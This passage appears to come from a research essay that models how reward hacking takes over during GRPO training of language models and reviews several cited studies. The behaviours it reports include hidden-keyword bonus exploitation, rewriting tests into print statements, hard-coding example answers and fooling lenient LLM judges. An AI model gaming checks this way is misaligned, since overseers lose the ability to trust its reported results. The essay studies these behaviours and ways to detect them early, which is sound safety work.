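| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | after 100 |

By step 100, 47.7% of the forest stories contained "Tuesday", a word with no natural place in them. Prime Intellect concluded that rarity delays a hack but does not prevent it. Every curve in this comparison predicts the same for a behavior with a positive reward gap and a starting share above zero.

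Its summary of the timing is less convincing. It reports that each doubling of the starting share saves three to five steps when the share is above about 1%, and that the relationship flattens below 1%, but in the table it gets steeper. From "midnight" to "Tuesday", the starting share falls by a factor of ten and the wait grows by more than 82 steps, or about 25 steps per halving.

### Comparing the waits with the curves

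The midpoint formulas can predict these waits once the measured wait for one word sets the time scale. The table uses "forgotten", which took 11 steps. An exponent of 3/2 corresponds to GRPO with very large groups, and an exponent of 2 corresponds to the ordinary softmax gradient.

| Word | Measured | Replicator equation | Exponent 3/2 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
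| Ocean | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | over 100 | 29 | 88 | 431 |

For every word, the ordinary gradient predicts a far slower takeover than the measured one. The measured takeover of "midnight" matches the replicator equation, those of "ocean" and "copper" fall between that equation and the 3/2 curve, and that of "Tuesday" comes later than both.

This ranking depends on the choice of reference word. If "midnight" sets the time scale, the 3/2 curve predicts steps 33, 41 and 58 for the three rarest words, and the ordinary gradient predicts 56, 84 and 165. All three measurements then fall between those two curves, and the replicator equation's predictions are much too early.

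The log-log slope of the wait against the starting share doesn't depend on a reference word. Across the five words that started below one half, it is about −0.55 if "Tuesday" crossed at step 101. The same fit to the predicted waits gives −0.25 for the replicator equation, −0.53 for the 3/2 curve and −0.94 for the ordinary gradient.

The 3/2 curve therefore fits best, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation may not be the reason. The optimizer Adam could produce a similar slope from the ordinary gradient, because it moves very rare behaviors at a rate proportional to the square root of their share. Prime Intellect's account doesn't specify the optimizer or whether the training program divided rewards by their standard deviation.

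The starting shares are also uncertain. They are all multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the three rarest words appeared three times, twice and once in 640 stories. A single appearance is compatible with a true share from about 0.004% to 0.9%. Over that range, the 3/2 curve puts the midpoint for "Tuesday" between step 37 and about step 560. The replicator equation puts it between steps 21 and 45, so sampling error in the count would not be enough on its own to make that equation fit a wait of more than 100 steps.

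A smaller reward gap for "Tuesday" might explain the difference. The full reward was a weighted average of the hidden bonus and a visible score for the task, and Prime Intellect doesn't explain what the visible score measured in the free-form stories. A word that spoils the story could lower that score. The two words differ in how easily they fit into a story, as well as in rarity. Rewarding "Tuesday" moved the shares of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, and "iron" rose by 20. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such side effects, since a forest story can easily include a copper key.

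Prime Intellect lists one result per word, without repeated runs. Two of its other experiments seem to share the same settings, yet they reached one half at steps 58 and 64, so a gap of one step between "ocean" and "copper" means very little.

### The effect of the visible task

In the other experiments, the hidden word was "silver" and the visible task was to write a short text under constraints such as exactly five sentences and no commas. Prime Intellect varied how it scored the constraints.

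| Visible score | Behavior of the score | Step at which half the answers contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Hacking spread fastest when the model could not do the visible task and slowest when it could make steady progress on it. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between two rewards for a limited learning signal.

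Neither the simplest version of the replicator equation nor the ordinary gradient has such competition. If using "silver" doesn't affect the visible score, that score averages the same with and without the word, so it cancels out of the reward gap. Dividing by the standard deviation does create competition, because a visible score that varies between answers raises the standard deviation and shrinks the push from the bonus. Honest attempts that sometimes pass slow down a rare exploit in the same way. A visible score stuck at 0 or 1 adds no variation, so the bonus has its full effect.

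Use of "silver" stayed near zero for a while and then climbed to about half within roughly 20 steps. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the takeover, as it would under any of these rules. The length of the flat stretch distinguishes the rules better. If the 20-step climb began at a share of 2% and ended at step 58, a logistic curve implies a starting share of about one in 80,000. The model would then probably not have used the word at all in the first 20 steps, so training would have had nothing to reinforce. The starting share would be about 0.25% on the 3/2 curve and about 0.6% under the ordinary gradient. Both are more believable, although early progress on the visible task could also have prolonged the flat stretch.

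### Which loophole takes off first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, controlled the starting shares much more carefully. Some language models used to judge mathematics answers accept nonsense such as a lone brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce 14 such patterns at low rates, estimated each rate from 4,000 samples for each set of prompts, then trained the model with GRPO against several of these judges. They dated the onset of exploitation to a rise of five percentage points, so their results describe the start of the curve rather than its midpoint.

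A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewarded answers per training step, calculated by multiplying its starting rate by the judge's probability of accepting it and by the 256 answers in a step. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure took off first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often took off first in only six.

Among these first takeoffs, the onset step was proportional to exposure to the power −1.03, so halving the exposure roughly doubled the wait. This matches the early part of the ordinary gradient's curve, where the wait is about 1/(s·p0). It also matches GRPO with groups of eight, the group size used in these runs, because GRPO behaves like the ordinary gradient while a behavior appears less than about once per group.

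Lyu and colleagues also tried a formula close to the replicator equation's midpoint: the logarithm of one over the starting rate, divided by the reward gap. Its rank correlation with the onset step was 0.73, compared with −0.84 for exposure. With only 14 onsets, that difference is weak evidence that exposure is the better predictor. The slope near −1 is stronger evidence, though six later runs with other starting mixtures reached onset at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

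A refined score, p·s/σ, did even better than exposure at separating exploited patterns from unexploited ones. It multiplies a pattern's starting rate p by the amount s by which its acceptance rate exceeds the average, then divides by the standard deviation of the reward σ. This is the rate at which GRPO initially raises the log-odds of a rare behavior. The score also helps explain why no pattern rose sharply on easy prompts. The judges already accepted 61% to 67% of all answers to those prompts, so many patterns had little or no advantage over an ordinary answer.

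In six runs, a second pattern later spread rapidly, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. A common pattern with a moderate reward can therefore spread first, before a rarer, better-rewarded one replaces it.

There is less evidence on how the size of the reward gap affects the slope. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0 to a judge's score when an answer had an irrelevant feature. When the feature was a particular output format, its frequency among high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. The replicator equation, with a gap equal to the bonus, predicts a rise more than three times as fast with the largest bonus as with the smallest.

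The researchers attribute the constant speed to the difficulty of the format, which the model produced in only 66% of attempts when they asked for it directly. Another possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward. If the bonus accounts for most of the variation in reward, a larger bonus increases both the gap and the standard deviation, and the two increases cancel.

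### SimHack's simulated takeovers

Deng and colleagues collected the largest set of takeovers, 325 training runs under 33 recipes. A recipe specifies the starting model, the order of the prompts and settings such as the learning rate. Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems with one of two loopholes. A model could either define its own test function or write code that handled only the examples in the prompt.

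In their simulator, SimHack, where each prompt has its own probabilities, a training step has three parts:

1. It draws a batch of answers from the current probabilities.
2. It scores each answer against the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
3. It adjusts the log-odds on every prompt, including prompts outside the batch.

The SimHack simulator uses real training runs to set how strongly a rewarded answer on one prompt affects each of the other prompts. An answer has an effect only if the simulator samples it, so rare hacks have little influence at first. SimHack therefore includes the dependence on sampling frequency that separates the policy gradient from the replicator equation.

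The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the small model under one recipe, then used it to predict the onset of hacking, when hacks reach half of all answers, for the larger model under eight recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimating the onset from five real runs of the target recipe gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

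One of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate, makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Both had zero error on it, probably because no run reached onset, in which case the evaluation uses the last training step as the onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, still about half that of the real runs.

Some of the findings agree with the simple curves. Onset came earlier with more answers per prompt, as the finite-group formula for GRPO predicts. But the researchers kept 16 prompts in each step, so going from 16 to 64 answers per prompt also quadrupled the batch. A larger batch makes training less likely to miss a rare hack for many steps in a row, which could explain part of the effect.

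The curves fit another result less well. One model hacked more often than another before training but took longer to reach a hacking rate of one half. For a single pair of behaviors with the same reward gap and learning rate, this cannot happen on average under any of the curves. It can happen if the reward gaps differ, or if one model's hacks are concentrated on a few prompts that have little influence on the rest.

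The order of the prompts also affected when hacking began, which a model with a single log-odds value cannot represent. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four orders designed to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. Putting easy problems first tended to make hacking start earlier. The researchers suggest that this groups the hard problems late in training, when correct answers are scarce and compete little with hacks. The honest pass rate falls during such a run, so the reward gap in favor of the exploit grows.

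A behavior that starts out rare can still overtake a more common one under GRPO. With the second loophole, many answers contained an ordinary mistake but still passed the examples. Code that deliberately hard-coded the example answers was much rarer at first, but it came to dominate. This is probably because hard-coding works on almost any problem, so rewarding it on one prompt encourages it on others, whereas an ordinary mistake helps only on its own problem.

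### A takeover with a retreat

The share of an exploit can also fall before it rises. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, programming problems and permission to rewrite the test function. They found three phases, which they saw in both models with each of five random seeds:

- In roughly the first ten steps, many answers rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed. The models wrote new tests that their own solutions could not pass.
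- From about step 10 to step 25, the models shifted toward solving the problems honestly, with limited success.
- After about step 25, rewriting returned in a form that worked. The models replaced the tests with print statements, which cannot fail.

Wu and Tang suggest that honest practice in the middle phase taught the models what a passing answer looks like. As with the clumsy and reliable exploits in an earlier example, selection between two kinds of rewriting could produce the same pattern without any such learning. Suppose 30% of answers contain rewrites that pass 5% of the time, 0.1% contain rewrites that always pass, and the rest are honest attempts that pass 25% of the time. Under the replicator equation with a learning rate of 0.3, the total share of rewriting changes as follows:

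| Step | All rewriting | Rewriting that always passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 18% | 3% |
| 24 | 30% | 22% |
| 30 | 56% | 53% |
| 40 | 92% | 92% |

In this example, total hacking falls and then rises again, while the reliable variant rises along a single S-shaped curve. A researcher who counted only successful hacks would hardly see the fall.

Wu and Tang's other experiments, which changed the reward available for honest work, fit this account. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer, went back to rewriting. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers per step could contribute to the update, and rewriting returned sooner when the limit was lower. To separate selection from learning, they would need to know the share of each kind of rewrite at every step, including the share of print-statement rewrites at the start.

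### Detecting growth while the rate is near zero

*Steering RL Training* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar loophole, where hacking was hard to notice at first. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers, or about one answer in every four batches of 256. Within 80 to 100 steps, hacks outnumbered correct answers in every unprotected run.

Sampling many more answers from saved copies of the model would make the early growth visible. When a behavior is rare, the standard error of its log-odds is about one divided by the square root of the number of times it appears. Detecting a doubling of the behavior's share takes roughly 12 appearances in the first sample and 24 in the second. If the share starts at 0.1%, each measurement requires about 12,000 answers, or nearly 50 training batches of 256.

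EleutherAI, a research group, tried to reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. This method draws answers from a process that often produces exploits, then weights each answer by how likely the original model would have been to start it the same way. EleutherAI trained a copy of the model to exploit faulty checkers, took the first words of that copy's reasoning, and had the original model continue from them.

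The importance-sampling estimates were far too low when exploits were rare. At the first checkpoint, direct sampling found a rate of 0.029%, and the importance-sampling estimate was about 100,000 times smaller. The estimates came within a factor of about six only when the true rate had reached 6.6%.

The method failed because it used borrowed reasoning that stated a plan to exploit the checker from its first words, while most early exploits seemed accidental. At the third checkpoint, 62.5% of exploits came from reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass".

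The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. From the first few checkpoints, it correctly separated the six cases in which exploits later exceeded 10% from the ten in which they did not. EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy task, because eight of the ten negative cases came from control models trained on unrelated data. The model also learned from worked examples of exploits rather than from rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can forecast a takeover in reinforcement learning.

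Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a precursor to reward exploitation, which they call PRIME. During training, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that pass a faulty checker without solving the task, and asked whether each program was correct, whether the checker would accept it, and what flaw it exploited. The PRIME score is the fraction of programs for which the model answered all three questions well.

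In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, the ability to predict the checker at step 47, and the ability to explain the exploit at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. The combined score crossed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier, but the researchers call that threshold descriptive and did not set it as a forecasting rule.

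The score helped predict the later hack rate even among checkpoints whose current rate was below 5%. Twenty steps later, the average rate was 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores. This is the strongest evidence so far that something measurable changes before the hack rate does. However, this group combines hack rates from 0.1% to 5%, so the score may partly reflect differences between checkpoints that finer sampling would also have revealed.

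Beigi and colleagues also took a model that had learned to hack and trained it with an accurate checker for 80 steps. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its PRIME score barely changed. When they restored the faulty checker, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 from the start of training. They take this as a sign that the model had kept the ability to hack.

No hidden ability is needed to explain the speed of the return. Going from 3% to 25% in 22 steps is a rise in log-odds of about 0.11 per step. During the first takeover, the high-scoring checkpoints went from below 5% to 37% in 20 steps, a rise of at least 0.12 per step. The second takeover was therefore no faster than the first at similar rates, and it was shorter because it started at 3%.

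### Reading takeovers from log-odds

An S-shaped graph is weak evidence about the learning rule that produced it, even when a formula fits it well. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how AI systems learn from experience in realistic environments, compared several S-shaped formulas. They fitted its data almost equally well, so its researchers chose among them by mechanism.

A plot of log-odds against training steps would distinguish the rules much better. With a fixed reward gap, the replicator equation gives a straight line, while the other rules give a curve that steepens until the midpoint and then flattens. When one behavior always earns the reward and the other never does, the curve is five times as steep at 50% as at 1% under GRPO with very large groups, and about 25 times as steep under the ordinary gradient.

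Prime Intellect's table of keywords implies that the log-odds rose by an average of 0.22 per step for "forgotten", 0.23 for "midnight", 0.12 for "ocean", 0.13 for "copper" and 0.06 for "Tuesday". These averages run from the start of training until the word's probability reached one half, or to step 100 for "Tuesday". If the reward gaps were equal, the replicator equation would give every word the same slope. The lower averages for rare words are consistent with log-odds that barely rise at first and then rise faster, though smaller reward gaps for awkward words would also lower them.

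Even a complete plot could mislead if the model's weights link the two behaviors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a checker that accepts all correct answers and some hacks. Both kinds earn the same reward, so under the replicator equation their ratio would never change. With shared weights and the ordinary gradient, the log-odds of hacks against correct answers instead change at the rate

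dz/dt = a(1 − a)·(L + q·D)

The fraction of answers that the checker accepts is a, and the fraction of accepted answers that are hacks is q. D measures how much the weight changes that favor hacks differ from those that favor correct answers, and it is never negative. L is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers. Hacks can therefore gain on correct answers without earning more reward than they do, and they gain faster as q grows if L and D stay the same. A bend in the log-odds plot could come from this link between the two preferences as well as from the learning rule.

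To separate these causes, researchers would need repeated runs that vary the starting share with the reward gap fixed, and others that vary the reward gap with the starting share fixed. They would also need to know the group size, the optimizer, and the number of answers of each kind for each prompt at each step. Published graphs usually show only a smoothed average over all prompts, which can bend even if every prompt follows a straight line.

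Deng and colleagues' data come closest. For the test-function loophole, they sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems before training, then labeled every answer in training as correct, a hack or neither. They plan to release the records, which would let others sort the problems by starting share and plot each group's log-odds separately.
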